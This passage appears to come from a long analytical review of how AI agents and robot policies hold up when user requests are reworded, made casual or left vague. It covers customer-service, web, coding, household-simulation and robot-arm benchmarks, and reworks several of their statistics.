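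The format changes are more informative because on GAIA they altered the question as well as the tools' output. One published example is "Please what is the population of paris in January 15, 2024? Thank you." Scores on this test stayed high. Lower case and added courtesies therefore seem to do little harm, so the drops on GAIA more likely came from typos, fragments, changed word order and lost details.

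Some variants may have lost details from the original requests. Rabanser and colleagues told GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but the only filter they describe removes variants shorter than ten characters. In one published example, the original asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The variant asks whether the tower is in France and then for the population of Paris, which leaves the agent little to work out. In another example, a traveller's three checked bags become three bags, though this comes from a more heavily rewritten set that the main results don't use. GAIA questions can depend on a single qualifier, and GAIA grades answers by exact match with some allowance for formatting. A variant that dropped a qualifier, or an instruction about the form of the answer, would cause a failure unrelated to style.

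### Why web tasks may magnify a misreading

Rabanser and colleagues offer a different explanation for the gap between the benchmarks. An airline agent has a short list of tools, and only a few sequences of calls make sense for each customer. If it slightly misreads a request to change a flight, it will probably still look up the booking and search for flights. An agent on the open web has far more possible next steps, so a slight misreading can grow with each search. The same can happen whenever agents write their own queries.

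It's plausible that misreadings compound, but then performance should drop more on tasks with more steps, and the study doesn't clearly show that. Rabanser and colleagues report no systematic relation between robustness and GAIA's three levels of difficulty, though in one figure caption they make an exception for rewording without giving a direction.

The gap may also come from the design of τ-bench, in which the written instructions normally go to a simulated customer, who then talks to the agent in its own words. If GPT-4o's typos and fragments were in those instructions, the simulated customer could have corrected them before the agent saw them. Rabanser and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the simulated customer to write in the matching style. How well it followed that instruction matters a great deal, because typos it removed could not affect the agent. Comparing the customer's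 messages in the original and reworded runs would show how much of the change reached the agent.

### Nine kinds of traveller

Some benchmarks vary the customer's manner. In *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), agents plan trips to American national parks for travellers played by GPT-5. Each traveller has a budget, other firm requirements and a goal, such as the lowest price. The agent succeeds if its plan meets the requirements and ranks in the top 5% of all possible plans for that goal.

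Each simulated traveller had one of nine communication styles. Some thanked the agent constantly, apologised for being a bother, suspected a scam, or demanded the reasoning behind every suggestion. Others told long stories, repeated themselves, swung between delight and despair, or started swearing when they didn't get what they wanted. The rest wrote numbered lists of requirements.

Qin and colleagues measured consistency with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of an agent's success rates across the nine styles divided by their mean. A lower value means that the agent's success rate varies less across styles. GPT-5 had the lowest, at about 13%, and the small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest, at 43%. Qin and colleagues conclude that communication style has a meaningful effect.

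They didn't test whether the differences between styles could be due to chance, and it seems that they could. The benchmark has 281 tasks, so if each model had one conversation per task, each style got about 31. Even if style made no difference, nine success rates from 31 conversations each would not be equal. For a model with true success rate $p$ and $n$ conversations per style, the coefficient of variation to expect from chance alone is about:

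$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,n}}$$

Qin and colleagues report success rates for seven of the models in a separate comparison of trusting and suspicious users, so readers can compare the reported variation with what chance would produce.

| Model | Approximate success rate | Reported variation | Variation expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 13% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39% | 19% | 22% |
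| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% | 30% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 29% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 39% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17% | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 43% | 42% |

Chance accounts for essentially all of the variation. GPT-5 looks the steadiest mainly because it succeeds most often, and the coefficient falls as the success rate rises. COMPASS gives no evidence that the styles do harm, but it doesn't rule harm out, because with 31 conversations per style, a style could lower an agent's score by ten points without standing out. A better design would give every task to all nine travellers, so that each task served as its own control.

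COMPASS also found that agents did worse when travellers took more turns to reveal all their requirements. Agents may have trouble with people who explain themselves gradually, or the slower conversations may simply have contained harder tasks. Travellers with more requirements need more turns to reveal them, and Qin and colleagues show separately that agents fail more often as the number of requirements grows.

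### Angry, impatient or vague customers

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *ECom-Bench*, did run the same tasks with different customers. Their benchmark imitates customer support for a seller of furniture and home appliances. GPT-4o was the agent, and another model, Qwen-Max, played customers who were calm or angry, patient or impatient, and either clear and professional or vague and colloquial. These are the average success rates for a single attempt:

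| Customer | Clear and professional | Vague and colloquial |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, patient | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Angry, patient | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| Calm, impatient | 48.1% | 45.0% |
| Angry, impatient | 46.6% | 40.0% |

Averaged over the other traits, vagueness lowered the agent's score by about 8 points, impatience by 6 and anger by 2. According to Wang and colleagues, vague customers don't know the technical terms, so they can't supply the keywords the agent needs for its tools, and impatient customers leave before they have answered all the agent's questions. The researchers suggest that angry customers push the agent into making up an answer when it should look one up.

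The explanations for the two larger effects both involve missing information. A customer who can't name the part that broke gives the agent less information, however polite or formal the message is. "Vague and colloquial" combines this problem with a casual style, so the 8-point effect can't all be attributed to style. Anger is the closest of the three to a pure change in tone, and it had the smallest effect. Separating the effect of style from that of missing information would require testing colloquial customers who name the product and fault exactly, and formal customers who can't.

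The results are also uncertain because Wang and colleagues used only 20 tasks. With three attempts at each task, the best and worst combinations in the table differ by about 11 conversations out of 60. The researchers picked these tasks because the customer's personality mattered in them, so the effects should be smaller on ordinary tasks.

Their stricter measure shows how little 20 tasks can settle. It is called pass^k, and it gives the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts. For a task with $c$ successes in $n$ attempts it equals:

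$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

An agent that succeeds in two of three attempts therefore scores 2/3 on pass^1, 1/3 on pass^2 and 0 on pass^3. Averaged over the tasks, pass^3 was 30% for both the calm, patient, clear customer and the angry, patient, vague one. It fell as low as 10% only for the customer with all three difficult traits, and the drop from 30% to 10% amounts to four tasks.

### Simulated customers are better behaved than real ones

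All three studies used language models to play the users. If those models write more politely, formally and completely than people do, the baseline in a customer-service benchmark is already an easy case, and agents that would struggle with ordinary customers can still get high scores.

To check this, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, with three different people for each task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators playing the customers instead. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

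For a second comparison, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), Wang, Geng and colleagues collected 2,124 conversations in which people planned trips, meals, gifts or how to learn a new skill with an AI assistant, and 1,856 in which a language model played the user. To measure style, they had GPT-4o label whole conversations, whereas Zhou and colleagues mostly counted set words and patterns in each message.

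| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service: messages with a polite word or phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Customer service: messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Customer service: messages that a classifier labels formal | 52% | 70% (default simulator) |
| Planning: polite conversations | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Planning: formal conversations | 49.8% | 77.9% |
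| Planning: average length of a user's message, in tokens | 37 | 178 |

The planning study is less controlled, because the people had 79 tasks and the simulated users only 22, and the two groups didn't always talk to the same models. These differences might affect message length, but they can hardly explain why almost all the simulated users were polite and almost none of the people were.

In one pair of conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, a person and GPT-4o each play a customer who wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asks for a name and postal code, the person types just "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gives the same details in full sentences and adds that it doesn't remember the order number. The agent finds GPT-4o's order immediately, but the person gets an authentication error and has to try again, and that conversation takes eight turns instead of three. One pair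 can't establish what caused the error, but a benchmark with only well-spoken customers would miss this sort of failure.

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with human users. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Each figure comes from about 500 conversations, so the 14-point gap is far too large to be chance.

It is unclear how much of the 14-point gap comes from style. The simulators also gave more of the relevant details up front and rarely pushed back, and either habit would help an agent regardless of tone. People playing a role can also forget a detail, such as the number of bags, and τ-bench then counts the conversation as a failure because the database doesn't match. Participants judged about 71% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures to have been successful. Part of the gap may therefore reflect human slips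 and strict scoring, and nobody has measured the effect of politeness and formality alone. Researchers could measure it by polishing the style of messages that people wrote, without adding any facts, and running the agent on both versions.

More capable models don't necessarily simulate customers more realistically, and asking them to behave naturally can make them less realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, acting as the customer, to vary its tone, reveal information gradually and show frustration after errors. Over 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share containing a long dash, which is common in language models' writing, rose from 59% to 73%, compared with under 2% for people. Overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 on an index that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings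 of the agent. Benchmarks that instruct a simulated customer to change its style, such as COMPASS and ECom-Bench, may therefore change its other behaviour too.

### What service transcripts leave out

Developing an agent on transcripts of real customers talking to human staff doesn't avoid these problems, because the customers' messages are also too polite. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) had a language model rate customers' messages on a five-point scale. Messages to human staff scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar than messages to chatbots, but they were no more informative.

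Zhang and Yu then tested whether the difference matters for the simple task of identifying what a customer wants from the first message. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 13,000 messages to human staff and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. Adding a terse and a polished rewrite of every training message raised accuracy by 2.9% in relative terms. Training on the terse rewrites alone lowered it by 2.6%, even though they most resembled the test messages, and training on the polished ones alone lowered it by 1.8%. Zhang and Yu conclude that a model needs variety in its training, not just the right style. But the combined set was three times as large as the others, so some of the gain may come from the extra examples.

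Zhang and Yu also left the model unchanged and had a second model rewrite customers' messages in the style of the training data before the first model classified them. This lowered accuracy by 1.9%, perhaps because the rewriting removed small clues to what the customer wanted. A loss of that size on 1,357 messages could be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. Restating a request before acting on it is an obvious remedy for an email assistant too, and this result is a reason to test it first. However, Zhang and Yu's rewrites made messages more like polite conversation, whereas an email assistant would turn them into plain commands, which may be safer.

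## Coding agents given casual requests

Customer-service benchmarks make their customers too polite. Coding benchmarks are also unrealistic, because their tasks come from detailed bug reports and developers seldom write to a coding agent that way.

The best-known coding benchmarks belong to the SWE-bench family. Each task uses a real software project as it was just before its maintainers fixed a bug or added a feature. The agent receives the project's files and a description of the problem, then edits the code. It succeeds if its version passes the tests that the maintainers' change made pass, without breaking anything that worked before.

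### What developers type

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared these descriptions with what developers actually write, using data from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The *SWE-chat* dataset comes from developers who installed a tool that saves their sessions with coding agents alongside their code. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. *RealSWE* used an earlier snapshot of 5,851 sessions.

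Kim and colleagues kept only the first message of each session, and only if it asked for new code or help with a bug. That left 1,589 messages, but people hadn't written most of them. 523 were plans drafted by the coding agent Claude Code, and hundreds more contained text that other tools had added. Removing these left 718 requests. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to label the style and content of these requests and of 1,229 problems from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

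| | Developers' requests | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| Usual tone | 87% casual | 94% formal |
| Usual sentence type | 51% commands | 89% statements |
| Contain only a problem statement | 64% | 2.5% |
| Bug reports that state the desired behaviour | 5% | 74% |
| Feature requests that give a reason | 9% | 96% |

The formality labels are somewhat unreliable. Two people who labelled a sample of the developers' requests agreed on formality 82% of the time, but most requests are casual, so they would often have agreed by chance. The developers may also not be typical, since they were early adopters of a new tool and all worked on public code. Still, the gaps in the table are so wide that correcting for either problem probably wouldn't eliminate them.

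Developers' requests therefore differ from benchmark problems in both style and content. If an agent does worse on realistic requests, either difference could be the cause.

### One bug report in three versions

To separate the two, Kim and colleagues divided each benchmark problem into fields. A bug report has five fields: the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce it, the environment (such as software versions) and anything else. A feature request has three: the requested feature, the motivation and anything else.

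GPT-5.4 first sorted every line into a field without changing a word. It then rewrote each field in the style most common among developers, as casual, confident commands that avoid "I". Code, error messages and file paths had to stay unchanged. Researchers can then vary the style independently of which fields are included. Only problems with all the fields qualified, though Kim and colleagues filled in a missing environment field for 101 bug reports. After quality checks, 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests remained.

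One of the bugs concerns Sphinx, a program that builds documentation. The GitHub user williamdes reported in *glossary duplicate term with a different case* (2020) that Sphinx had started to reject a glossary that listed both "MySQL" and "mysql". The middle column below is written in the style of Kim and colleagues' rewrites but isn't one of them.

| Field | Original report | Casual, everything kept | Problem statement only |
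|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Error: "duplicate term description of mysql, other instance in glossary" | Fix this glossary error, it's just different casing (same error message) | "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing." (same error message) |
| Desired behaviour | "MySQL != mysql term right ?" | Treat MySQL and mysql as two different terms | |
| Steps to reproduce | Commands to download a project, install Sphinx and build the documentation | Run these to get the error (same commands) | |
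| Environment | Unix, Python 3.6, Sphinx 3.0.0 | It's Unix, Python 3.6, Sphinx 3.0.0 | |
| Anything else | The error appeared hours ago, perhaps with a new release | Started a few hours ago, probably the new release | |

The first two versions contain the same information, so a difference in success between them would be due to style. The third leaves out four of the five fields.

### The loss under realistic requests

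For their main comparison, Kim and colleagues gave each task one realistic version. About three quarters of these contained only the problem statement, and the rest added some miscellaneous context. Seven models attempted every task three times in each version, all using the same simple program that lets a model run commands. All seven solved fewer tasks:

| Model | Original | Realistic | Change in points |
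|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

The average loss is 6.4 points, or about 14% of the original successes. Bug fixes lost 9.1 points and feature requests 3.7.

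MiMo V2.5 Pro also moved from fourth place to second in the ranking. Kim and colleagues emphasize this because it costs less than half as much per task as Qwen3.7 Plus, which it overtook. The evidence for a real change is weak. The models in second to fifth place started within 1.7 points of each other, and rerunning a model on the same wording often moves its score by a point or two. Kim and colleagues report a significant shift of 3.7 points between MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus (95% interval 0.7 to 7.3), but that calculation counts a task as solved only if at least two of the three runs solved it. Using the average success rates in the table, the shift is only 1.5 points. The reported shift also has a $p$-value of 0.04, which is weak evidence for one pair selected from the 21 possible pairs of seven models.

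### Casual wording with nothing left out

The 6.4-point loss still combines the effects of style and content. So do the results of an earlier paper, *Saving SWE-Bench* by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, which turned benchmark tasks into user-style requests. Kim and colleagues point out that those rewrites changed several properties of a request at once, so the results don't show which one caused a change in performance.

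Kim and colleagues therefore ran a control with four of their models, the two from DeepSeek and the two called MiMo. They first made the request casual and kept every field, then removed fields step by step. These are the average changes in success at each step, in percentage points:

| Step | Bug fixes | Feature requests |
|---|---|---|
| Make the wording casual, keep everything | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Remove the lesser fields | −1.8 | +0.7 |
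| Remove the desired behaviour (bugs) or motivation (features) | −8.0 | −3.4 |
| Total | −9.8 | −4.5 |

The lesser fields are the steps to reproduce, environment and miscellaneous context for bugs, and only the miscellaneous context for features.

For bug fixes, casual wording accounts for none of the loss. The four models' scores changed by between −1.6 and +0.9 points, and three improved slightly. For feature requests, the range was −3.9 to +0.7. None of the eight comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (the smallest corrected $p$-value was about 0.35).

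Removing the desired behaviour had a much larger effect, significant for all four models. The Sphinx bug illustrates why. An agent that receives only the problem statement could remove the error by turning off the warning, ignoring duplicates, or storing "MySQL" and "mysql" as separate terms. A Sphinx maintainer chose the last option and tested that the program no longer converts terms to lower case. An agent that only silenced the warning would presumably fail that test. Even the maintainer's choice broke other projects that relied on Sphinx ignoring capitals, and he had to add a second fix.

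Because the request left that choice open, the 8-point loss doesn't count as a failure of the invariance test.

That figure may also exaggerate what a developer would gain by adding a sentence about the desired behaviour. At least 45% of the 381 tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, where each problem has a list of requirements specifying the behaviour that the tests check. Kim and colleagues merged this list into the problem description before dividing the description into fields. For a bug, most of the requirements would fall under desired behaviour, so removing that field would remove the specification that the tests follow. For a feature request, they would mostly fall under the requested feature, which is never removed. This could be one reason why feature requests lost less.

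The evidence that stating a motivation helps is weaker. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash did significantly worse without one, losing 7.1 points, and a test across all four models gave a $p$-value of 0.076.

### Why casual wording may matter less in coding

Nobody has tested why style had so little effect here, so what follows is conjecture.

The simplest explanation is that the kind of action required is never ambiguous. Every task in these benchmarks calls for a change to the code, and the surrounding instructions presumably make this clear. In the email tests, formal wording sometimes led the agent to make no tool call. A coding agent with a project open and instructions to repair it is much less likely to treat the request as a remark.

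The rewriting rules also preserved the words that a coding agent searches for. An agent can search Sphinx's files for "duplicate term description" and find the line that prints the error, however the rest of the request is worded. In question answering, much of the harm seems to have come from rewrites that changed names or spelling, and *RealSWE* deliberately kept those details unchanged.

Coding agents may also cope better with casual requests because they get feedback. A coding agent can run the failing example, see that the error is still there and try something else, and agents in the main comparison averaged between 43 and 84 steps per task. Search agents also work in steps, but they get no error message when they follow the wrong film director, and they lost about 5 points to informal wording.

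*RepoMirage* (2026) gives some indirect support to the idea that agents rely heavily on the project itself. It kept the requested fixes the same but changed the projects so that agents had to gather information from more files. Average success across eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, a far larger drop than casual wording caused. However, a harder search would lower success whether or not the files also help agents interpret requests. A more direct test would repeat the style control with agents that can read the project but not run code. If feedback from running code protects agents, casual wording should then lower their success.

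### What the control could have missed

For bug fixes, the four 95% intervals rule out a loss of much more than 5 points from casual wording. A loss of 5 points would be small next to the 22 points that an email assistant lost on one benchmark when requests were indirect, but a loss of 2 or 3 points remains possible. The results for feature requests are less precise. DeepSeek V4 Pro's interval runs from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6, so the effect could still be as large as the one on search agents. The average loss of 1.8 points is two fifths of the total loss on feature requests in the control, so it is hard to dismiss entirely.

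The rewrites only turned formal reports into casual commands, and casual wording was also among the least harmful styles in the email tests. *RealSWE* doesn't test courteous requests, such as "I was wondering whether you might look into the glossary error", or hints, such as "the glossary is being weird about mysql again".

The change in style was also fairly mild. The published rewrites are in clear, correct English, without typos or slang. When people compared pairs of requests without knowing which was which, they judged the rewrite more casual 82% of the time, so the tone may hardly have changed for nearly a fifth of the tasks. Some of the originals were not very formal to begin with, such as "MySQL != mysql term right ?"

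The models may also have memorised some of the tasks, since the benchmark problems and their fixes are public. A model that has memorised the fix for a particular error message needs little else from the request. This would hide an effect of style that might appear in a private project.

Finally, the control used only four models, and Kim and colleagues note that neither it nor their main comparison included leading systems such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. More capable models could be even less sensitive to style, but the email tests give no reason to assume so.

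### Vague requests to newer agents

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra, but varied what the user revealed as well as how the user spoke. For example, a clear user might write that exported dates are one day early, while a vague user might write that the export looks off. The vague message contains less information, as do the messages from a furniture seller's vague customers.

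In one experiment, four agents attempted the same 50 tasks with two kinds of simulated user. The first always described the problem clearly and was right about its cause. The second varied from message to message, as real developers do, and could be vague or mistaken. With the second user, GPT-6-Astra needed an average of 2.9 turns instead of 2.5, and Claude Opus 5 needed 2.5 instead of 2.3, while Kimi-K3 needed slightly fewer turns. Differences this small on 50 tasks may be partly due to chance, and a user who is wrong about the cause misleads the agent however the request is worded.

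The benchmark is more informative about what happens after a poor first request. GPT-6-Astra solved 12.5% of all 72 tasks in the first turn but 81.9% by the eighth, as the simulated user answered questions and pointed out what was still broken. *RealSWE* allows no such replies, so it probably overstates how much missing information hurts developers' results by the end of a session. But much of the work of clarifying and correcting falls to the developers. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted or corrected it in about half.

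## Household agents and robots given reworded instructions

Developers often give household agents and robots their final training on a few fixed sentences, then test them on the same ones. General assistants and coding agents, by contrast, run on models that have learned from requests in many styles. If success can depend on familiar wording, the effect should be easiest to see in household agents and robots.

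ALFWorld simulates a household in text. The agent reads that a room contains, for example, a bed, a side table and four drawers, and it types commands such as "take book 3 from diningtable 1". It has to open a drawer to learn what is inside. All the instructions come from twelve templates, two for each of six kinds of chore.

Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, turned 226 of these instructions into a benchmark called ALFWorld-Para. Gemini 3 Flash reworded the action and the object separately:

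| Part reworded | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | put a book in sidetable |
| Action | Different verb | set a book in the sidetable |
| Action | Two steps | grasp a book and put it in the sidetable |
| Action | Polite request | could you put a book in the sidetable? |
| Action | Question | is the book in the sidetable yet? |
| Action | Hint | the sidetable is currently missing a book |
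| Object | Word added | put a hardcover book in the accent side table |
| Object | Noun replaced | put a novel in the end table |

There are nine action rewordings (the table has five of them), two object rewordings and 18 combinations, which makes 6,554 instructions.

Kim and colleagues describe the last change as synonym substitution, but it also includes narrower names, such as "gala" for an apple, and a few archaic ones, such as "cackleberry" for an egg. They found that 97% of 328 sampled rewrites kept the original task, but the people who checked them had a list of every object in the simulation. The agent doesn't have this list, so if it is looking for a novel and sees a "book", it has some reason to keep looking.

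### Replacing the noun does most of the harm

The main agents were small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, trained on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning, which rewards completed tasks. The researchers used four training algorithms (PPO, GRPO, GiGPO and StraTA) and compared the results with general models that had no ALFWorld training. These are some of the success rates:

| Agent | Original | Action reworded | Word added to object | Object noun replaced |
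|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, 7B | 95.8% | 89.2% | 86.8% | 12.1% |
| StraTA, 7B | 92.1% | 89.6% | 85.5% | 15.0% |
| StraTA, 1.5B | 91.6% | 84.4% | 71.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, untrained | 54.0% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3, 14B, untrained | 82.1% | 77.5% | 72.9% | 31.7% |
| Mistral Small 3, 24B, untrained | 80.7% | 76.5% | 72.0% | 44.2% |

The last two columns include instructions with the action reworded as well. Kim and colleagues report overall relative drops of 21 to 52%, but those averages depend on the mix of rewordings. Ten of the 29 types of rewording replace the nouns, and those ten account for most of the drop.

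Questions and hints were the only action rewordings that did much harm, which is consistent with the losses that indirect requests caused in email assistants. A request like "Is the book in the sidetable yet?" could also be a genuine question, which the agent has no way to answer in ALFWorld.

The researchers built a second benchmark, ScienceWorld-Para, from 82 instructions for simple science experiments, which ScienceWorld scores from 0 to 100. Four trained 7B agents averaged 50.9 with the original wording and between 50.4 and 52.2 with the action reworded. Adding a word to the objects' names lowered the average to 47.7, and replacing the nouns lowered it to 29.9. Even phrasing the action as a question or hint did little harm, but this was a mild test because the instructions run to several sentences and the researchers reworded the action only once in each, so the other steps remained explicit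 commands.

### The agents can match the names but leave the object

Kim and colleagues tested whether training on twelve templates had erased the models' knowledge that, for example, a novel is a book. They asked each model to match each of the 111 replacement names in ALFWorld-Para to one of 82 listed object types. The 7B models got nearly 80% right and the 1.5B models about 50%, compared with 1.2% for guessing. Reinforcement learning hardly changed either model size's score.

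The agents might also have failed because they never found the object. The researchers therefore counted only the steps at which the object to be picked up was in view:

$$\text{taken rate} = \frac{\text{steps at which the agent takes the target}}{\text{steps at which the target is in view and not yet taken}}$$

With the original names, the trained agents' taken rate was over 90%. With replaced nouns, it was between 20 and 56%.

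The taken rate somewhat exaggerates the problem because it pools steps across episodes. If an agent takes the book at once in one episode and fails to take it for nine steps in another, its taken rate is 10%, although it took the book in half of the episodes. But the success rates also show a serious problem. Most instructions name an item and a place, and the rewrites replace both nouns. If a model recognises 78% of the names and its errors are independent, it should recognise both about 61% of the time ($0.78^2$). Given its usual success rate of 89%, GiGPO-7B should then complete about 54% of the tasks, but it completed 12%.

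So the main problem is that the agent doesn't act on the match between the two names, even though the model can make that match when asked and the object is in front of the agent.

The matching question is easier than the task in one way, because it lists every possible object. During a search, the agent can't rule out that the next drawer holds something labelled "novel". Kim and colleagues also tried a version in between, in which they asked the agent's own model at every step which of the objects seen so far the instruction meant. They allowed it to answer "none" and put its answer into the instruction. Success with replaced nouns rose from 12% to 24% for GiGPO-7B and from 15% to 42% for StraTA-7B. Asking directly helps, but the agents still fail to use much of the matching ability their models show when given the full list.

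The narrow training doesn't seem to have created this weakness. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B lost 87% of its successes when the nouns changed as well as the action, and GiGPO-7B lost 86%. Training greatly improved the agent's performance with familiar names, but little of that improvement carried over to new ones.

### Translating the noun before the agent reads it

BINDIntent, the researchers' proposed fix, leaves the agent unchanged and replaces the user's noun with the simulation's label. It measures the noun's distance from each label seen so far, using word vectors based on ConceptNet, a database of relations between words. It accepts only exact matches at first, then more distant ones as the episode goes on.

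The difficulty is knowing when to stop waiting for a better match. Let $p$ be the probability that an unseen object would match less well than the best one so far, and let $k$ be the number of places still unexplored. The probability that the current best match stays the best is then:

$$P = p^k$$

If $p$ is 0.9, $P$ is 0.43 with eight drawers unopened and 0.81 with two. BINDIntent estimates $p$ by fitting a distribution to the distances of the candidates it has seen. It then commits at random, with the chance of having committed by any step equal to the highest $P$ so far.

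When nouns were replaced, BINDIntent raised the trained agents' success rates by 17.5 to 49.1 percentage points, with GiGPO-7B going from 12% to 58%. A simpler program that always substituted the closest label immediately raised GiGPO-7B to only 42%. It also lowered success with unchanged nouns from 89% to 63%, because it often chose the wrong object before the right one appeared. The gains in ScienceWorld were smaller, at 7 to 10 points. When the nouns were unchanged, BINDIntent lowered the success rates of untrained models with 14 billion parameters or more by about 3 to 4 points.

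BINDIntent changes only the nouns, so the recovery confirms that the nouns were the main obstacle. But the program gets its synonyms from ConceptNet, so the agent uses no more of its own knowledge than before.

### Robot arms trained on ten sentences

A vision-language-action policy is a model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot. LIBERO, the standard simulation benchmark for such policies, has four suites of ten tasks. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested policies whose final training was on these tasks, with one fixed instruction sentence for each.

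The researchers ran each policy from the same starting arrangements of objects, once with the training sentence and once with a paraphrase. In one suite, the robot must pick up a particular black bowl and put it on a plate. OpenVLA, a 7B policy, fell from an 85.6% success rate to 47.6% with the paraphrase. The 95% interval for this 38-point loss is 31 to 45 points, or 22 to 53 if it also accounts for the suite having only ten tasks. Repeating the run with the training sentence changed the score by only 2 points.

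A language model had checked the paraphrases, but one of the researchers later judged that 78 of the 240 used across all the tests altered the task. Leaving those out hardly changed the result, a loss of 35.7 points.

The loss varied with the kind of rewording:

| Change | Effect on OpenVLA's success, in points |
|---|---|
| Synonyms for verbs and minor nouns | −14.8 |
| Conversational or polite phrasing | −28.0 |
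| Typos and irregular capitals | −28.8 |
| New sentence structure | −48.0 |

Li and colleagues meant their paraphrases to keep every reference to an object intact, unlike those in ALFWorld-Para. The benchmark *LIBERO-Para* does change those references and attributes most of the drop in success to these changes. On the suite that both studies used, its paraphrases lowered the success rate of the stronger policy, OpenVLA-OFT, by about 33 points, compared with 10 for those of Li and colleagues. The two sets differ in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if object names matter most for that policy. Newer policies still vary widely, with success rates on *LIBERO-Para* ranging from 51% to 82% in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026).

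A common remedy with language models is to ask the same question in several ways and take the majority answer. Li and colleagues tried the equivalent with OpenVLA, giving it three paraphrases at every step and executing the movement closest to the other two. The success rate was 53.2%, not clearly better than with one paraphrase. Voting can cancel errors that differ between wordings but not errors they share, so agreement between paraphrases doesn't show that the movement is right.

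### Stable because it ignores the instruction

Like the chatbot DynoNet, a robot policy may withstand paraphrases only because it ignores the wording. To detect this, Li and colleagues gave policies the instruction for a different task and checked whether they still completed the original one, which would show that they didn't need the instruction.

| Policy and suite | Right instruction | Wrong instruction | Effect of a paraphrase, in points |
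|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, bowl positions | 85.6% | 2.4% | −38.0 |
| OpenVLA, grocery items | 87.6% | 1.2% | −15.6 |
| OpenVLA, varied goals | 76.0% | 0% | −36.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, bowl positions | 96.8% | 74.4% | −1.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, grocery items | 98.0% | 96.4% | −1.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, varied goals | 100% | 0% | −10.4 |
| π0.5, bowl positions | 98.8% | 72.4% | −1.2 |
| π0.5, grocery items | 98.0% | 32.0% | +1.0 |
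| π0.5, varied goals | 97.2% | 0% | −7.2 |

When the instruction named the wrong grocery item, OpenVLA-OFT still fetched the original one 96% of the time, so its stability under paraphrase in that suite cannot show whether it understands the words. In the suite of varied goals, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 10 points there, which shows that it can follow most rewordings. The grocery result for π0.5 is also encouraging, because that policy relied on the instruction for about two thirds of its success and paraphrasing still did not lower its score.

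A short argument in *APT* (2026) explains how a policy can learn to ignore language. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. Then:

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side is how much the instruction reveals about the action once the policy has seen the image, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If each scene always comes with the same instruction, the right side is zero and the instruction adds no information about the action. With ten equally common tasks in one scene, the right side is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

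Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *LIBERO-Plus* that policies trained this way largely ignore language. The wrong-instruction test shows that this is true of some policies in some suites, but not of OpenVLA in any suite.

Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on 210 paraphrases of the ten bowl instructions, which changed the effect of paraphrasing on its success rate from a 38-point loss to a 2-point gain. The same amount of training on the original instructions still left a 32-point loss. The policy trained on paraphrases also improved on conversational phrasings left out of its training. It hadn't become stable by ignoring language, since it succeeded only 2.8% of the time when given the wrong instruction.

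However, the retrained policy may now ignore real changes to the task (over-stability). On paraphrases that the human judge thought had changed the task, it lost only 1.9 points on the original task, while the comparison policy lost 40. Alternatively, the judge may have been too strict.

### The arm that returns to the old place

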